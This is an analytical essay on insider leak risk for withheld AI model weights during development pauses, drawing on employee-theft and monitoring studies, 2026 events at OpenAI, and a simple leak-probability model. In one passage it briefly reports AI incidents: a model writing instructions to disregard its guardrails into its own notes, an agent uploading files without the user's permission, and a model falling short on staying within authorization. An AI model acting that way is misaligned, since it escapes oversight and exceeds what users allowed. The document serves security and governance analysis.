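Some staff must be able to move the weights to a new data centre, restore them after a failure and change the system that controls access. RAND would allow 20 people to make copies at SL3, and even a stricter company would need a few. They are usually the people the company trusts most, and requiring a colleague's approval still limits what one of them can do alone. But they know the controls well, and some may supervise the people who are supposed to check them. Anthropic's exclusion of sophisticated insiders reflects this difficulty.

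Screening might find some of the people who pose a risk. RAND suggests extensive checks every six months for anyone with access to weights or other sensitive systems. Such checks may reveal debts, lies or contact with a foreign government more easily than a sincere belief that the public should have the model. An employee who comes to that belief during a pause may have passed every check without hiding anything.

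The proposal to protect weights from everyone "up to and including the CEO" is more useful against theft than against leaks. A chief executive who wants to publish a model can usually order its release, so only a board, a government or an agreement with other companies could prevent it. Without such a restriction, access controls protect a pause from staff but not from the chief executive.

Restrictions also do nothing about copies that have already left the developer, such as the ones behind the LLaMA and Miqu leaks. A developer that pauses can ask partners to delete their copies, but it can't easily verify that they have done so. RAND recommends that developers at SL3 give no third-party service access to the weights. Before sending out the first copy, a company that might later withhold a model has to decide whether to follow that rule.

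## Morale and trust during a pause

However tightly a company restricts access, a few people must still be able to reach a withheld model's weights, and the company depends on their goodwill. A pause can damage their morale and their trust in the reasons their leaders give.

Morale and trust often fall together, but not always. Suppose a company shelves a model after an engineer has spent a year on it, and moves her to security work that bores her. Her morale is low, but if she has seen the test results and believes that the model is dangerous, she has no reason to leak it and is more likely to look for another job. A colleague might enjoy his new work and like his team, yet no longer believe the main argument against a leak because he thinks managers invented the danger to protect sales of an older product.

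Distrust contributes to a leak more directly than low morale does. Few employees see all of a model's test results, so most have to rely on what the company tells them. Someone who thinks the company is lying falls back on their own impression, and the unilateralist's curse is at its worst when people act on private impressions. Low morale weakens restraints such as loyalty to colleagues and the wish to keep a job. Trust also differs from legitimacy, since staff can believe that a model is dangerous and still think the chief executive had no right to decide alone.

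### Theft in three factories

Greenberg (1990), in *Employee Theft as a Reaction to Underpayment Inequity*, studied how people respond when managers explain a loss well or badly. He followed three plants in the American Midwest owned by one parts manufacturer. After losing two large contracts, the company cut everyone's pay by 15% for ten weeks at two of the plants instead of laying people off. The third plant didn't depend on those contracts and kept its normal pay.

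Greenberg chose at random which of the two plants would get a full explanation. The president met the staff there for about 90 minutes, expressed regret, showed charts of the firm's finances, promised that nobody would lose their job, and spent about an hour answering questions. At the other plant, a vice president spoke for about 15 minutes, blamed the lost contracts, did not apologise, and offered to take one or two questions before catching a plane.

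Every week, representatives from headquarters, who did not know what Greenberg expected to find, measured the share of each plant's tools and supplies that had gone missing without a known cause such as waste or sales. During the pay cut, the share was 8.9% at the plant with the brief announcement, 5.7% at the plant with the full explanation and 3.7% at the plant with normal pay. The plants did not differ significantly in the ten weeks before the cut or the ten weeks after it ended. The full explanation seems to have prevented about 60% of the extra theft.

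Workers who heard the full explanation did not feel more underpaid than before. At the plant with the brief announcement, 12 of the 52 remaining workers resigned during the cut, compared with 5% or fewer elsewhere.

Greenberg had theft figures only for whole plants, so he could not tell whether the people who resigned had also been stealing. With just three plants, he could not rule out that some other difference between them explained the results. The two announcements also differed in length, detail, sympathy and the rank of the speaker. He could not say which of these mattered, so a company that wanted the same benefit would have to copy the whole approach.

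Stealing tools is very different from leaking a model. Factory workers could take small things they might use, at little risk, and many probably saw this as making up for lost wages. Leaking weights would be one serious act that gained the leaker nothing and might harm strangers. Greenberg could not tell whether the workers wanted the goods or wanted to hurt the company, and only the second would be a motive for a leak. A researcher on a paused project also keeps her salary, so she has no lost wages to make up for.

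The more transferable result is that people accept a loss better when somebody senior explains it honestly and stays to answer questions. The pay cut also had a fixed end, and theft returned to normal when pay did. Resentment of a pause might fade in the same way, but any weights leaked in the meantime would stay public.

In *Correlates of Employee Theft*, a survey of staff at 18 fast-food restaurants, the theft that staff had observed was related to how fairly they thought the restaurant made decisions and how wrong they thought stealing was. Job satisfaction and the fairness of pay did not help explain it. This is only one survey, but it suggests that unhappy employees are not necessarily dishonest.

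### Support from the employer

Companies usually manage insider risk by restricting staff, watching them and punishing offenders. In *The Critical Role of Positive Incentives for Reducing Insider Threats*, Moore, Perl and colleagues (2016) call these measures *negative incentives*. They worked at the Software Engineering Institute, the part of Carnegie Mellon University that houses CERT, and asked whether *positive incentives* such as fair treatment, recognition and attentive supervisors could also help.

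One study began with three real incidents in which a disgruntled insider deliberately did harm. It rated each insider from −2 to +2 on how absorbed they were in the job, how well they got on with colleagues, and how supported they felt by the organisation. The score for support was negative in all three incidents, for absorption in two, and for relations with colleagues in one. One insider seemed fairly engaged in the work while acting against the employer. Three cases can't establish a pattern, but they show that a manager who looks only for bored or isolated people could miss someone dangerous.

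Moore and colleagues then surveyed people who handled insider cases, one from each of 23 organisations. The respondents estimated how often staff stole data or sabotaged systems, and how well supported and fairly treated staff generally felt. The researchers did not ask employees about their own misconduct, because people rarely admit to it. On five-point scales, each extra point of support went with about one point less misbehaviour (slope −1.04, 95% confidence interval −2.71 to −0.41). The slope for fairness was −0.35.

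The researchers warned that they could not generalise from these organisations to others. Only 22% of respondents answered every question, so the team had to estimate the missing answers statistically. Each respondent also judged both the staff's mood and their misconduct, and a security officer who has just dealt with a theft may take a gloomy view of both.

One simulation modeled a company of about 1,000 people, of whom 45% were dissatisfied and 18% so disgruntled that they might want to harm it. If 0.2% of the disgruntled group attacked each year, the company would have about six incidents in 20 years. That number halved when people became dissatisfied 50% more slowly and recovered 50% faster. These results depend on the model's assumptions, and the team chose several of them, including the 0.2%, because they seemed plausible.

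The institute's insider-threat centre later recommended that employers use positive incentives, in *A New Best Practice* (2018). The article *Reducing insider risk through positive deterrence* argues that employers who keep tightening controls will eventually lose their staff's goodwill. An AI company guarding a dangerous model may have to accept some of that loss.

### Staff who know they are being watched

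Restrictions on access usually come with monitoring. Thiel, Bonner and colleagues (2022) argue in *Monitoring Employees Makes Them More Likely to Break Rules* that monitoring can encourage the behaviour it is supposed to prevent. Chase Thiel, who studies business ethics at the University of Wyoming, told the business site BRINK that his team had found a strong correlation between monitoring and "employee deviance", a term he used for anything from sabotage and theft to turning up late.

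Starling Insights' *Monitoring employees makes them more likely to break rules* reports the researchers' view that monitored employees unconsciously feel less responsible for their own conduct. Employees who feel fairly treated are less likely to lose that sense of responsibility. This could matter for the few people who can copy a model, because security staff cannot watch everything and rely partly on those people's consciences. The company loses that safeguard if they come to think of protecting the weights as the security team's job.

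But much of the misconduct in this research is minor, and taking long breaks in response to being tracked is not a step toward leaking a model. An alert that goes off when somebody copies the weights is also less intrusive than software that records a whole working day, and it may stop a leak. These findings support explaining monitoring and keeping it narrow, but they are a weak reason to stop monitoring access to weights.

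Meta's Model Capability Initiative shows how a company can lose trust by mishandling the data it collects. From April, the programme recorded keystrokes and mouse movements to train Meta's AI systems, and most employees had to take part. Private conversations and information about people's performance then became visible across the company, according to Jacobs in *Meta hits pause on AI training project*. Meta said it had no sign that employees had improperly accessed the data, and suspended the programme while it investigated. One employee wrote, "I am incensed," and complained that Meta had not locked down the data as promised.

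Meta was collecting training data, but a developer that monitors the people who handle a withheld model to protect its weights will hold equally sensitive records about them. It also needs their cooperation more than most employers do.

### How the companies treated staff in 2026

#### New work

Both OpenAI and Anthropic moved technical staff to security or alignment work around the time of their pauses. The Indian Express reported that Thibault Sottiaux, the executive who oversees product development at OpenAI, took charge of securing the company's internal systems.

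Such moves are probably better for morale than leaving people idle, and they give staff a part in ending the pause. An engineer who repairs the flaws that caused a halt can see that they were real, which helps with trust. But unwelcome transfers were among the grievances behind the sabotage cases that CERT studied. Neither company has published anything about how the staff it moved feel or how much choice they had.

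#### Published reasons

When OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorization", CBS News reported. She also mentioned how it reported its work to users. Earlier that month OpenAI had described six cases of worrying behaviour by its models. In one, an unreleased research model wrote instructions to disregard its guardrails into its own notes. In another, an agent uploaded files to the internet without asking the user.

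Specific incidents like these are easier to believe than a general appeal to safety, because staff can ask the people who saw them. Jain's statement about GPT-6.1 is vaguer. An engineer who had worked on the model might want to know how far it fell short and whether more training could have fixed it. She may have heard more inside the company, but outsiders can't tell whether anyone stayed for an hour to answer questions, as the factory's president did.

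#### Outlets for dissent

On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, four outside organisations that will assess its safety work from inside the company, according to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Apollo planned to place a team of six there for four months to examine whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice.

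The rules make it awkward for an employee with doubts to talk to these assessors. If the assessors are approached by someone OpenAI has not approved in advance, they must involve the company before any substantive conversation, according to Head Topics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Apollo also cannot publish what it hears from staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so.

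Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, complained that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for such schemes exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors over time. Anthropic places fewer limits on what its staff may tell METR.

These schemes mainly serve people who worry that a company is careless. Apollo will check OpenAI's claims that its models are safe, but its role does not include investigating claims that a model is too dangerous to release. Neither company is publicly known to have offered an independent review to staff who think it is too cautious, although the same assessors could carry one out. Such a review could strengthen trust even if it upheld the pause, because sceptical staff would have a conclusion from someone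 with no sales at stake.

### After the October firings

OpenAI's dismissal of Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang may have damaged trust among the people who stayed. The timing was unfortunate, because the phone checks before the dismissals seem to have taken place during the September pause. Security investigators also called in other people, Hindustan Times reported, so some current employees may have gone through a similar interview and kept their jobs.

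Most of what is known about the effect on staff comes from the people OpenAI dismissed. Korbak said former colleagues were now afraid of raising safety concerns. Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that if recently normal conduct was now grounds for dismissal, everyone was "left guessing where the line is". They also described rumours inside the company, including one about a board-level memo, and said OpenAI had never put that accusation to them.

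In a public post quoted by Forlini, Wang warned the remaining staff more bluntly that anyone who raised concerns or worked closely with outside safety groups "could be next, without being told why". By the time of the firings, 394 OpenAI employees had signed *Pacing the Frontier*, according to the three researchers. If Wang's fear is widespread, it could affect hundreds of people.

OpenAI, which denies punishing anyone for speaking out, said it was still committed to bringing in outside evaluators, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). A spokesperson told CBS News that safety teams see internal information that requires deep trust, and that people cannot work together without that trust. If the three fired employees did mishandle secrets, ignoring it might have made colleagues who had kept the rules trust the company less.

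The three researchers have an interest in how people see their dismissal, and nobody has published a survey of the staff who remain. In early October thezvi noted that people at OpenAI had made no public comment. They may have been afraid, agreed with the company or followed legal advice. He argued that OpenAI would have endorsed the letter's requests whether or not it meant to honour them, and that it could regain trust only by showing that outspoken staff were safe.

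The firings did not silence everyone. In November, Reuters and Mills published articles based on people familiar with OpenAI, though some of these sources may have left the company. Fear may have discouraged people from criticising OpenAI under their own names more than from criticising it anonymously.

Investigating employees could lower or raise the risk of a leak. An employee who has seen investigators examine colleagues' phones may expect to be caught for leaking. But frightened employees may also avoid the conversations in which a doubter could learn that a model really is dangerous. They may hesitate to report a colleague who seems angry enough to do something drastic, because they don't know how the security team will react.

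### Access and morale together

The chance of at least one leak is 1 − (1 − p)^N, where N is the number of people with access and p is each person's chance of leaking. Restricting access lowers N, but it may also change p through its effect on staff. Suppose 1,000 people can reach a withheld model's weights and each has a one-in-10,000 chance of leaking them during the pause. The chance of a leak is 9.5%. If the company limits access to 50 people and p stays the same, the chance falls to 0.5%.

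If the extra checks offend those 50 people and make each of them ten times as likely to leak the weights, the chance of a leak rises to 4.9%, still about half of what it was with 1,000 people. Because the company has cut the number of people to a twentieth, p would have to rise about twentyfold to cancel the gain.

| People with access | Each person's chance of leaking (p) | Chance of at least one leak |
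|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.0001 | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 0.00005 | 4.9% |
| 50 | 0.0001 | 0.5% |
| 50 | 0.001 | 4.9% |
| 50 | 0.002 | 9.5% |

Better treatment could lower the chance of a leak without any new restrictions. If it halved p, the chance would also fall to 4.9%, as the second row shows. Halving p and limiting access to 50 people would reduce the chance to about 0.25%, so a company has reason to do both.

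The factory evidence makes a twentyfold rise look unlikely. The share of missing stock at the plant with the brief announcement was 2.4 times the share at the plant with normal pay. If p rose by the same factor, the risk from 50 people would be only 1.2%. Restrictions also upset the people who lose access. Those people can no longer leak the weights, though they can still resign or pass on what they know. The 50 who keep their access may feel trusted.

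But humiliating a single trusted engineer could undo all the benefit of removing 950 people. If that engineer then had a 9% chance of leaking the weights and the other 49 people kept their original chance, the total risk would be back at 9.5%.

Changes in mood may also have a larger proportional effect on rare acts than on common ones. Suppose willingness to break rules follows a bell curve, and everybody's willingness rises by 0.4 standard deviations. An act that one person in ten commits, such as taking small items home, would become nearly twice as common, while an act that one person in 10,000 commits would become about 4.5 times as common. A rise of 0.84 standard deviations would make the rarer act twenty times as common. Nobody knows whether willingness to leak a model follows such a curve, but the example shows why a doubling of petty theft would be a poor guide to how much the risk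 of a leak had grown.

All these probabilities are invented. A developer could measure N by counting the people whose permissions let them copy the weights, and compare the counts before and after restricting access. It could not measure p by counting leaks, because there are no known leaks of this kind. A record without leaks is also weak evidence that p is low. If 1,000 people had access, the developer would need about 30 years without a leak to be 95% confident that each person's yearly chance of leaking was below one in 10,000.

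A company could track morale and trust by surveying staff before and after it restricts access to the weights, and by counting resignations among the people who still have access. If only 50 people are surveyed, an outside organisation might have to run the survey, since staff would worry that managers could recognise their answers.
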